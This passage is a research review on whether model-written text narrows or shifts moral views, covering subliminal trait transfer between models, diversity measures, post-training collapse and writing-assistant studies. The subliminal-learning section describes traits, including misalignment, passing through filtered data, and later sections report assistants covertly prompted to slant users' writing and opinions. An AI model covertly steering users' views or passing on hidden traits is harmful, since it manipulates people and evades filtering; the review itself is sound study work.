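A model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write number sequences. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. The researchers also studied whether misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could spread in this way.

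The effect seemed to require both models to have the same base. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if a student starts with the same internal numbers as its teacher, training on the teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction. They found no transfer between models that started from different numbers.

Later work supports the main finding. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to preferences for particular actors and politicians. However, the strength of transfer varied between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect.

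Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student must share a base for a preference to transfer. They trained students on numbers written by teachers biased toward an animal. A student passed if it ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. With Pythia, a small open model, 97 percent of students passed when teacher and student had the same base. Among those that passed, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 percent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. When they had different architectures, 14 percent passed, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but the effect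 is usually small.

Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept the teacher's frequencies. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in the Pythia family of models, but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo family.

Researchers have not settled how the rest of the signal works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes it to steering vectors, patterns that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to bring out a trait. Preferences that such a vector could not bring out, including those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students either. These patterns are partly specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weak. But Tang and colleagues found that once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's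 own preference, steering no longer helped predict transfer.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a student model picks up one trait from its teacher, it tends to pick up similar ones too. A student that picks up its teacher's view on eating meat might also pick up related views on hunting or fur, but nobody seems to have tested this with moral views.

The shared-base condition limits how much hidden transfer can contribute to the feedback loop. Text on the open web comes from many models, so a new model will rarely share a base with most of them. A company that builds several versions on one base and trains each on the output of the last comes much closer to the conditions for strong transfer. Filtering might not prevent this transfer, because the company could remove every moral statement from a set of arithmetic problems written by the older model and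 still pass on some of that model's leanings.

Traits may spread further through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, one by Draganov and colleagues and one by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which found that preferences could pass between different families of models through filtered natural-language text. Most moral text also states its view openly, so models can learn that view without any hidden signal.

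### Would the theorem hold for moral views?

No study seems to have tested chains of models that pass on moral dilemmas or arguments. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists recent studies of chains, which cover drifting text, cooperation, invented languages and the decline of models trained on their own output. The closest work on value-laden stories is by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), whose chains of prompts, according to Perez and colleagues, showed human-like biases towards gender stereotypes and information about threats. The case for moral convergence therefore depends on how well real models meet the theorem's conditions.

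The learners would have to combine a prior with data roughly as Bayesian learners do. Zhu and Griffiths cite several papers as evidence that models do this when they learn from a prompt. Guo and colleagues regard the question as open for retraining, which matters more to the feedback loop.

All the learners would also need the same prior. Successive commercial models do not strictly meet this condition, because they differ in design, training data and post-training. But Griffiths and Kalish define a prior broadly, as everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including what it has learned about other subjects. Models trained on much the same web text and tuned to give similar answers could therefore have quite similar priors. If a developer changed its post-training rules with each model, the moral views the chain was converging on would change each time, and the developer's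 choices would influence them more than the chain did.

Real models most clearly violate the condition that each learner learns only from the previous one, because every training set includes fresh human text. This text changes where the chain ends. In the earlier example, where the prior is worth ten texts, support for the view settles at 77 percent instead of 90 if half of each generation's ten texts are fresh and evenly split for and against the view. With 100 texts per generation, half of them fresh, it settles at 57 percent.

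Adding more fresh texts here moves the end point towards human opinion, whereas more data in the closed chain only delayed reaching it. The long-run balance depends only on the weight of the prior and the number of fresh texts in each generation, while the recycled texts affect how quickly the chain gets there. If the prior were worth a million texts, even 100,000 fresh ones per generation would leave support at 86 percent. Nobody has measured how many texts a language model's moral prior is worth, so the theorem cannot show how much fresh text would be enough.

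A chain of models can also keep its original content without any fresh text if each generation learns from more data than the last. Chazelle and Wang proved that for a fixed list of possible hypotheses, the data needs to grow only very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations. It has to grow faster for hypotheses that vary continuously, as shares of opinion do. If the number of texts in the example started at 100 and doubled each generation, support would settle at about 57 percent. All the extra text could come from the previous model, because a larger sample gives a more accurate picture of what that model learned. This works only if the model does not sharpen its answers.

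## Are the moral views in model output narrower than people's, and are they narrowing further?

The convergence theorem predicts where a chain of models would end up, but it doesn't show how far the moral views in today's model output already differ from people's. Researchers have tried to measure that difference, but some of their measures can't distinguish a narrower set of views from a merely different one.

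### Measuring the spread of opinion

Suppose a survey asks people how wrong an act is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and a researcher asks a model the same question many times. The table compares invented answers from people and from three models.

| | Share giving each answer, 1 to 5 | Average | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers | Total variation distance from people | Wasserstein distance from people |
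|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10/20/30/25/15% | 3.15 | 2.23 | 4.7 | – | – |
| Model A | 0/5/25/60/10% | 3.75 | 1.49 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0/10/65/25/0% | 3.15 | 1.24 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 15/25/30/20/10% | 2.85 | 2.23 | 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess an answer drawn at random. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share times the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share. Entropy is zero if everyone agrees and 2.32 bits if all five answers are equally common. The effective number of answers, 2 raised to the power of the entropy, is the number of equally common answers that would be just as hard to guess. Both figures are lower for Models A and B than for people, so both models show narrowing.

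Neither figure can be used to detect drift, because neither depends on which answers are common. Model C's shares are the human shares in reverse order, so its average is lower than people's but its entropy is the same.

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale those answers would have to move. Between people and Model A, the upward moves add up to 0.65 and the downward moves to 0.05. The Wasserstein distance is their sum, 0.70, while the average rises by their difference, 0.60. Both distances respond to any kind of change, so a large value doesn't establish narrowing. Models A and B have the same total variation distance from people, but only A's average has shifted.

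Entropy also has limits, because it ignores how far apart the answers are. If half of a population answered 1 and the other half answered 5, the entropy would be only 1 bit, lower than Model A's, even though the population would be sharply divided. Rare views also barely affect entropy, since a view with a 1 percent share contributes less than 0.07 bits. A researcher worried about minority views should therefore also check which human answers the model almost never gives. Model A almost never answers 1, which 10 percent of people chose.

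Measuring the diversity of moral views also requires deciding which differences matter. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only in relation to a stated context. Suppose two essays oppose euthanasia, one on religious grounds and the other out of concern for disabled patients. They count as one view if we compare only their conclusions, but as two if we also compare their arguments.

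### How a comparison can mislead

Researchers usually make a model pick from fixed options so they can compare its answers with survey responses. But people mostly get free-text answers from models. A model that always picks 4 on a survey scale might write a balanced discussion when it can answer freely. Even if it writes the same discussion every time, each reader sees several views.

Free text can also presuppose norms that no survey item covers. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words specified a male nurse, more of the stories involved same-sex couples. Counting explicit moral verdicts would not reveal this pattern.

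The effect of the reply format seems to vary by question. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and required a one-word reply. Oak made up about 95 percent of the answers to the tree request, and it was just as dominant when the models could reply at length. For painters, Picasso was the usual one-word answer, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common choice in longer replies.

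Comparing one model with many people creates another problem. A person who answered the same moral question 50 times would probably say much the same thing each time, so a consistent model is not narrower than a consistent person. The model's consistency matters because it answers so many people. Ideally, researchers studying the feedback loop would compare all the moral text that models produce with all that people write, weighting each model by how much people use it.

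Parikh took a simpler approach, counting one answer per model and one per person in each of 14 categories. The models' answers were their most frequent ones, and the people's were the first answers American undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer in each group came from 75 percent of the models and 34 percent of the students. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is good evidence that models as a group give a narrower range of answers than people, but the categories were things like trees and tools. Among all 96 categories, the least concentrated that Parikh lists is "virtue", where the top answer, honesty, had a 23 percent share. Moral vocabulary may be more varied than most, but naming a virtue differs from taking a moral position.

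Small changes in wording can also produce or remove apparent narrowing. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30 percent of the answers were diamond, but when he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88 percent were. Asking about "assisted dying" rather than "ending a patient's life" could easily make as much difference to how concentrated the answers are, so a finding that rests on one phrasing of a moral question deserves caution.

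Small samples lower the measured entropy, because rare answers are often missing from them. If we drew ten answers at random from the people in the table, their entropy would average about 0.3 bits less than the population's. A researcher who compared ten answers from a model with a thousand from people would find the model's views narrower even if the underlying distributions were identical. Averaging over many questions reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

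### How models answer moral questions

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models read 116 short scenes of bad or unusual behaviour and rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. He compared their average ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans, published in 2015. Most of the scenes are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In one authority scene, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

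The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as people. But on average the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The theory associates this pattern with political liberals. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller and earlier ones.

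This is evidence of drift but not of narrowing, because Kirgis compared averages. Models from different developers also clustered separately, so people who use different chatbots may encounter somewhat different moral outlooks.

Kirgis used a single human sample and asked most models each question only ten times. He also could not tell which part of training produced the gaps. The loyalty result might come from honesty training, since many loyalty scenes set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly. He tested models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

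Because the human sample was American, the comparison can reveal a liberal lean but not a Western one. The evidence for a Western lean in these studies is mostly indirect. Lee, Lee and Cho suggest that Western-centric training text and the cultural norms of the people who rate answers could both lead models to favour individual rights over loyalty and authority, but they didn't test either explanation. Parikh cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models' opinions cluster around those of a particular demographic group.

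A model's default lean would matter less if the model reflected the views of whoever was asking. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) tested this by assigning seven models 200 randomly generated identities, which varied in age, religion, occupation, country and other details. Under each identity, the models answered two standard questionnaires about morality and values on six-point scales. On average, about 60 percent of the answers to a question were the same option, and for some questions the figure was over 95 percent. Three separate sets of identities gave nearly identical results.

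Lee and colleagues converted entropy into an inertia index, which is 0 when all six options are equally common and 1 when every answer is the same. Fairness scored 0.50 and harm 0.46, while authority, purity and loyalty to one's group scored between 0.17 and 0.20. Some identities shifted some answers. In three models, the average score for valuing tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious identities to 4.32 for Orthodox ones, though Lee and colleagues note that this could be a stereotype.

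It is less clear that this makes the models narrower than people. Lee and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and most people of any age or religion probably agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong. Demographic details may predict such judgements poorly, in which case an accurate imitation of people would not vary much with those details either. Shuffling the questionnaire also changed the results, moving harm from first to second among the five foundations and authority from last to fourth. Still, the results show that adding a random identity to the prompt is an unreliable way to get varied answers about harm and fairness.

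### Where post-training removes variety

Reward training can turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's output. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard formula. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to p × e^(βr), where p is the starting model's probability, r is the answer's reward, and a higher β lets training move the model further from its starting point to increase reward.

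Suppose raters prefer answer X to answer Y 55 percent of the time. The usual way of turning preferences into rewards then gives X a reward about 0.2 higher than Y's (the natural logarithm of 55/45). If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the tuned model will give X 55 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 10, and 99 percent when β is 25. This resembles sharpening by temperature, but the training amplifies the raters' majority.

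Dierking and colleagues then tested one-sided training on cultural values. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They tuned copies of three models toward one side of each of six such pairs. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training set. The shift also appeared when models answered in their own words.

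The models also got worse at taking the other side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the value they were told to follow. Further training on identifying the matching answers restored much of the lost ability, while the side they took by default stayed mostly the same. A narrow default and an inability to argue for other views are therefore partly separate problems. The experiment shows what strong one-sided training can do, but commercial developers combine many objectives and don't usually train for one side of a cultural divide, so it doesn't show what has happened to any product.

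In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model. Its developer tuned it in the ordinary way and released copies from each stage of training. They compared 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, generating 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then tuning on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the pretrained model's diversity.

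| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version's large early loss of variety is relevant to the feedback loop because two other models wrote its fine-tuning data, about 2.3 million examples. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow source. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model but learned from a broader mix of data, and it recovered some of the variety. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

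On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the Think version's answers lost 78 percent of their diversity in meaning. They still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, according to a program that checks pairs of texts for contradiction. The Instruct version's answers no longer contradicted one another more often than they agreed, which suggests that they had become more alike in position as well as expression. But Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think version's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or just incoherence.

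In the Think version's short stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words alone would have wrongly suggested that the stories' meaning had become more varied.

Some of the variety lost in tuning was wrong answers, since pretrained models make many mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained in one test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained in one programming test. Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can separate mistakes from worthwhile variety in the same way. In exchange for the lost variety, tuning produced stories that a model used as a judge rated above the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time.

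Parikh's results from other versions of Olmo also suggest that answers narrow during supervised fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter version, that stage raised the share of answers matching the most common answer among commercial models from 23 to 54 percent, and later stages changed it little. But the pretrained model already ranked that common answer first among the leading candidates in 68 percent of categories, so fine-tuning seems mainly to have strengthened preferences from pretraining. If the same holds for moral views, narrowing would favor the views that were already most common in the web text.

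### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that models converge comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related content. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

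When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

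In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the clusters, the baseline and the conclusion about remedies. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and reanalysed 2,150 that Jiang's team had shared from the original project. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the old ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6 percent of the new answers and 3.3 percent of the old ones. The rest contained many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

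The reanalysis corrects the description on this point but does little to weaken the worry. If 80 or 90 percent of essays about euthanasia relied on the same argument, few readers would be reassured to learn that the others used dozens of different ones. Some of the apparent variety also came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the answers that committed to one, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86.

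The criticism of the baseline is more damaging. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more alike than answers to different requests, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Two essays that reach opposite verdicts on abortion could therefore score as very similar.

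The original effect doesn't disappear under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team had a proper human comparison, though, and people may repeat some of the same ideas, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that crowdworkers had used language models to write most of the answers. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the Artificial Hivemind, but leave open whether it exists. In a revised version of their paper, dated 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues word all three disputed points more cautiously.

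Parikh counts identical one-word answers, which avoids the problem of similarity scores, and also compares the models with people. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Together, these studies make it likely that models converge more than people do on simple open-ended requests, but it is uncertain how far this extends to moral argument.

Jiang and colleagues' work on ratings, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine, may bear more directly on moral text. In that work, twenty-five people rated each of several hundred answers. Reward models, also called preference models, agreed less well with people's average ratings when the raters disagreed with one another or when the answers were of similar quality. A developer who used these models might therefore train a system to favour one of several answers that people like equally. But some of the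 drop in agreement is statistically expected, because correlations usually shrink when the items being compared are nearly equal.

### Can prompts bring the variety back?

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a method of selecting words that its inventors claimed would increase variety. When it failed to solve the problem, they inferred that developers needed to act during training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that the original human evaluations of min-p never showed that it increased variety.

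They tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. It was easier to get more varied language this way than more varied ideas. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled.

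Parikh found that asking models for something different can produce a new consensus. When he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but durian made up 44 percent of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84 percent. A user who asks for an unusual view on eating meat might likewise get the view that models most often treat as unusual.

The evidence on switching off a model's written reasoning is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues found that it did not restore the variety of the Think models' answers, and concluded that the loss cannot be addressed when people use the model. Their conclusion has the same weakness as Jiang and colleagues', because it rests on a test of only one remedy. Parikh tested 25 commercial models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 of them gave less conventional answers without it. These models may have learned to answer with or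 without reasoning, whereas the Think models had learned always to reason first. The studies also measured different things, since Parikh looked at how far a model's answers departed from other models' answers rather than at their variety.

Asking a model for a particular moral position will probably work better than asking for variety in general. Before their one-sided training, the models in Dierking and colleagues' experiments usually followed an instruction to favour either side of a value. But someone who just asks whether eating meat is wrong will get the default answer, and that answer can enter later training data even if the model could have written something else.

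### Are newer models narrower?

Parikh's census includes the longest run of releases, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. He measures how surprising a model's answers are, given the answers of all the other models. Each additional bit means the answers are half as common among the other models, so a falling score means the answers are becoming more conventional. The scores below are for releases from six developers.

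| | Earlier release | Later release | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5: 2.06 | 6.1 Sol: 1.24 | |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 releases: 1.20 to 1.57 | |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | v3-0324: 1.61 | v3.2: 3.23 | v4-pro: 1.81 |

Even on these non-moral questions, there is no general trend toward narrower answers. Across 58 models from these families, newer releases were somewhat more conventional (correlation −0.27), but that comparison mixes small, cheap models with flagships. When Parikh compared similar models, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily explain. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over time, while recent Claude models became less conventional and DeepSeek fluctuated.

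Kirgis found something closer to a trend in moral judgements, with more capable models further from the human average. But this finding concerns drift from that average rather than narrowing, and the models he compared differed in size as well as age. The two results together don't show that moral views in model output are steadily narrowing.

Comparisons between older and newer models can also easily suggest false trends. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, the river metaphor made up 90.2 percent of the older group's answers and 80.5 percent of the newer group's. This drop isn't good evidence of greater variety, because the older group contained only open models and received a slightly different prompt, and some of the newer models' answers gave several metaphors to choose from.

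To test soundly for moral narrowing, researchers would put the same questions to every release in several model families, comparing flagships with flagships and small models with small models. They would use several fixed wordings of each question and collect both ratings and free text. Two hundred answers per question would give a standard error of about 0.08 bits for a model like Model A, compared with 0.34 bits for ten answers. Researchers should keep some questions unpublished so that developers cannot train on them by accident. They would also have to test models soon after release and save the answers, because developers sometimes withdraw models, as they did with two of Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 before the team had finished its checks.

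The human benchmark needs a date and regular updates, because people's views change too. Suppose the entropy of people's answers fell from 2.2 to 2.0 bits over five years, and that of models' answers fell from 1.5 to 1.3. Both would have narrowed, but the gap between them would be the same. Comparing new models with a survey from 2015 would miss the change in people's answers. Given what happened to Schaeffer and colleagues' attempt, researchers may need to interview people in person or otherwise verify that no model wrote the answers.

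Researchers also need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Parikh repeated 31 of his questions on 41 models after about three months, and the answers differed between the two rounds barely more than between two random halves of the same data. The settings researchers request may also have no effect. When Parikh asked for the least random output, the answers from 47 of the 105 models he tested were no less varied.

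Even a clear decline in moral variety from one release to the next would not show that the feedback loop had caused it, because post-training alone can change a model's score substantially. DeepSeek v3.2 scores twice as high as v3-0324, although both come from the same pretrained model. Developers also change model size, reasoning settings and the principles they train for. A steady level of variety wouldn't show that the loop was harmless either, because better post-training could mask losses in the pretrained model.

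Tracing an answer back to training data can suggest a cause but rarely settles it. When Parikh told models to pick any word, they gave "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model never produced it in 199 attempts after pretraining, but produced it 14 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in one synthetic part of the data, a random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Model-written text could plausibly have led to the habit in this way, but Parikh describes the link as correlational. Establishing the cause would require training the model again without those examples. For moral views, the equivalent would be to train two models with the same method, one with AI-written moral text in its data and one with human text on the same subjects, and compare the spread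 of their answers.

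## Does writing with AI change the views people put on the page?

A model's leanings can reach later training data through people's posts only if writing with the model changes the views they express. To test whether it does, some researchers made an assistant argue for one side, to see how far its suggestions can move a writer. Others used ordinary chatbots without telling them to take a side, which is closer to everyday use.

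### Assistants that argue for one side

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its words one at a time or ignore them. Hidden instructions made the model praise social media to some of these participants and criticize it to the rest.

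Another 500 people then judged each sentence. Participants whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Haste explains some of this, because people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most toward their assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes still shifted about half as much. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant.

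The writers' opinions shifted too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with about half for their posts. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Web crawlers collect posts, not private opinions, so training data could shift further than public opinion has. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in opinion was probably temporary but did not test whether it lasted.

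The first study used a topic on which few people have entrenched views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on more contested issues, with 2,582 people. The questions included whether the death penalty should be illegal, whether felons should be allowed to vote, and whether schools should use standardized tests, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The death penalty is a moral question, so this study bears more directly on moral opinion than the first.

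The second of the new experiments also had a better baseline. Jakesch and colleagues had asked people about their earlier views only after the writing task, when the assistant had already influenced their answers. In the new experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before the task. Those who then wrote with a slanted version of GPT-4 moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), reports that the views expressed in the writing also shifted.

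The abstract doesn't give the size of the shift. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a news aggregator's summary.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the assistant's suggestions as static text, to separate the effect of reading an argument from the effect of writing with it. The static text had less influence, so the researchers conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to include its viewpoint in their own writing. But Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, which seems to conflict with that conclusion.

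*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) may reconcile the two findings. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions on the social media question. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out what they thought. They then took a direction from a suggestion and developed it in their own words. A topic was much more likely to appear in the essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

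A model's idea can therefore get into a post without any of its wording. Someone defending eating meat might see a suggestion about climate change and spend three paragraphs answering it, without discussing the animals. Her verdict would be the same, but she would have written about different considerations on her own.

Warnings did not help in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, whether people saw them before or after using the assistant. Most participants in both studies did not notice the slant. Even among people who disagreed with GPT-3's suggestions about social media, only 30 percent called them unbalanced. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

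These experiments used strong manipulation. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86 percent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the side it was told to support, and few commercial assistants push a position that hard. But participants used the assistant only once, for a few minutes, while people may use a commercial one every day. Jakesch and colleagues expected that training on assisted writing would make future models more opinionated, but they did not test this.

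### Ordinary chatbots

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that had no instructions to take a side. Across three linked studies, 2,939 British adults wrote about politics and 11,091 others rated the texts. The models, all current in mid-2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. All three now have successors.

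In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three propositions from a pool of 100. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

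Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and usually slightly. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience probably doesn't explain the preference.

More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. Röttger and colleagues excluded cases in which the writer had preferred their own version, since few people would publish a draft they liked less. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem more hopeful and optimistic, and less angry and disgusted. People often express moral condemnation through anger and disgust, so writers who use AI for a moral complaint might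 seem more confident but less outraged.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This counts against the objection that the chatbots merely helped people say what they already thought. Someone who holds a firm view but writes awkwardly may sound hesitant, and a better paragraph could correct that, but then readers' impressions would have become more accurate. Most writers also disliked the idea of an assistant making them look more extreme.

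A change of 4.5 points is small for any single paragraph, but it could add up. The three models almost always changed readers' impressions in the same direction, so the effects would not cancel out if the public used a mixture of them. The change was also larger when the model did more of the writing. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated on 100-point scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model knew only how far the writer agreed with the proposition, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. If people ask a model to draft a paragraph on euthanasia, the text is therefore likely to take on more of the model's manner than if they ask it to polish one.

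### Hardening and narrowing together

The paragraphs also became more alike with AI assistance. Readers' ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes. Confidence ratings, for example, rose on average while their standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, because writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points and those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

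Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not how many different positions they took. Hardening can also reduce the number of positions, depending on how far it goes. The table shows what happens to the invented distribution of opinion on eating meat used earlier if an assistant makes some or all of the tentative posts certain without changing anyone's side.

| | Certainly acceptable | Probably acceptable | Probably wrong | Certainly wrong | Certain either way | Effective number of positions |
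|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Half of tentative posts harden | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 65% | 3.7 |
| All tentative posts harden | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 2.0 |

In the middle row, far more posts express certainty, but the range of positions is slightly wider than before because the posts are spread more evenly across the four positions. The range falls below its starting level once about 60 percent of the tentative posts have become certain. If all of them do, only the two positions furthest apart remain. A model trained on the posts in the last row would have no examples of people who were unsure about meat, although most of the writers had been.

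### Can developers remove the added extremity?

As a first remedy, Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 new writers a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited no more than the others and liked the model's version just as much.

A further study with 769 writers tested a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. The model's paragraphs added 7.4 points of extremity without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the improvement was real, most of the added extremity remained.

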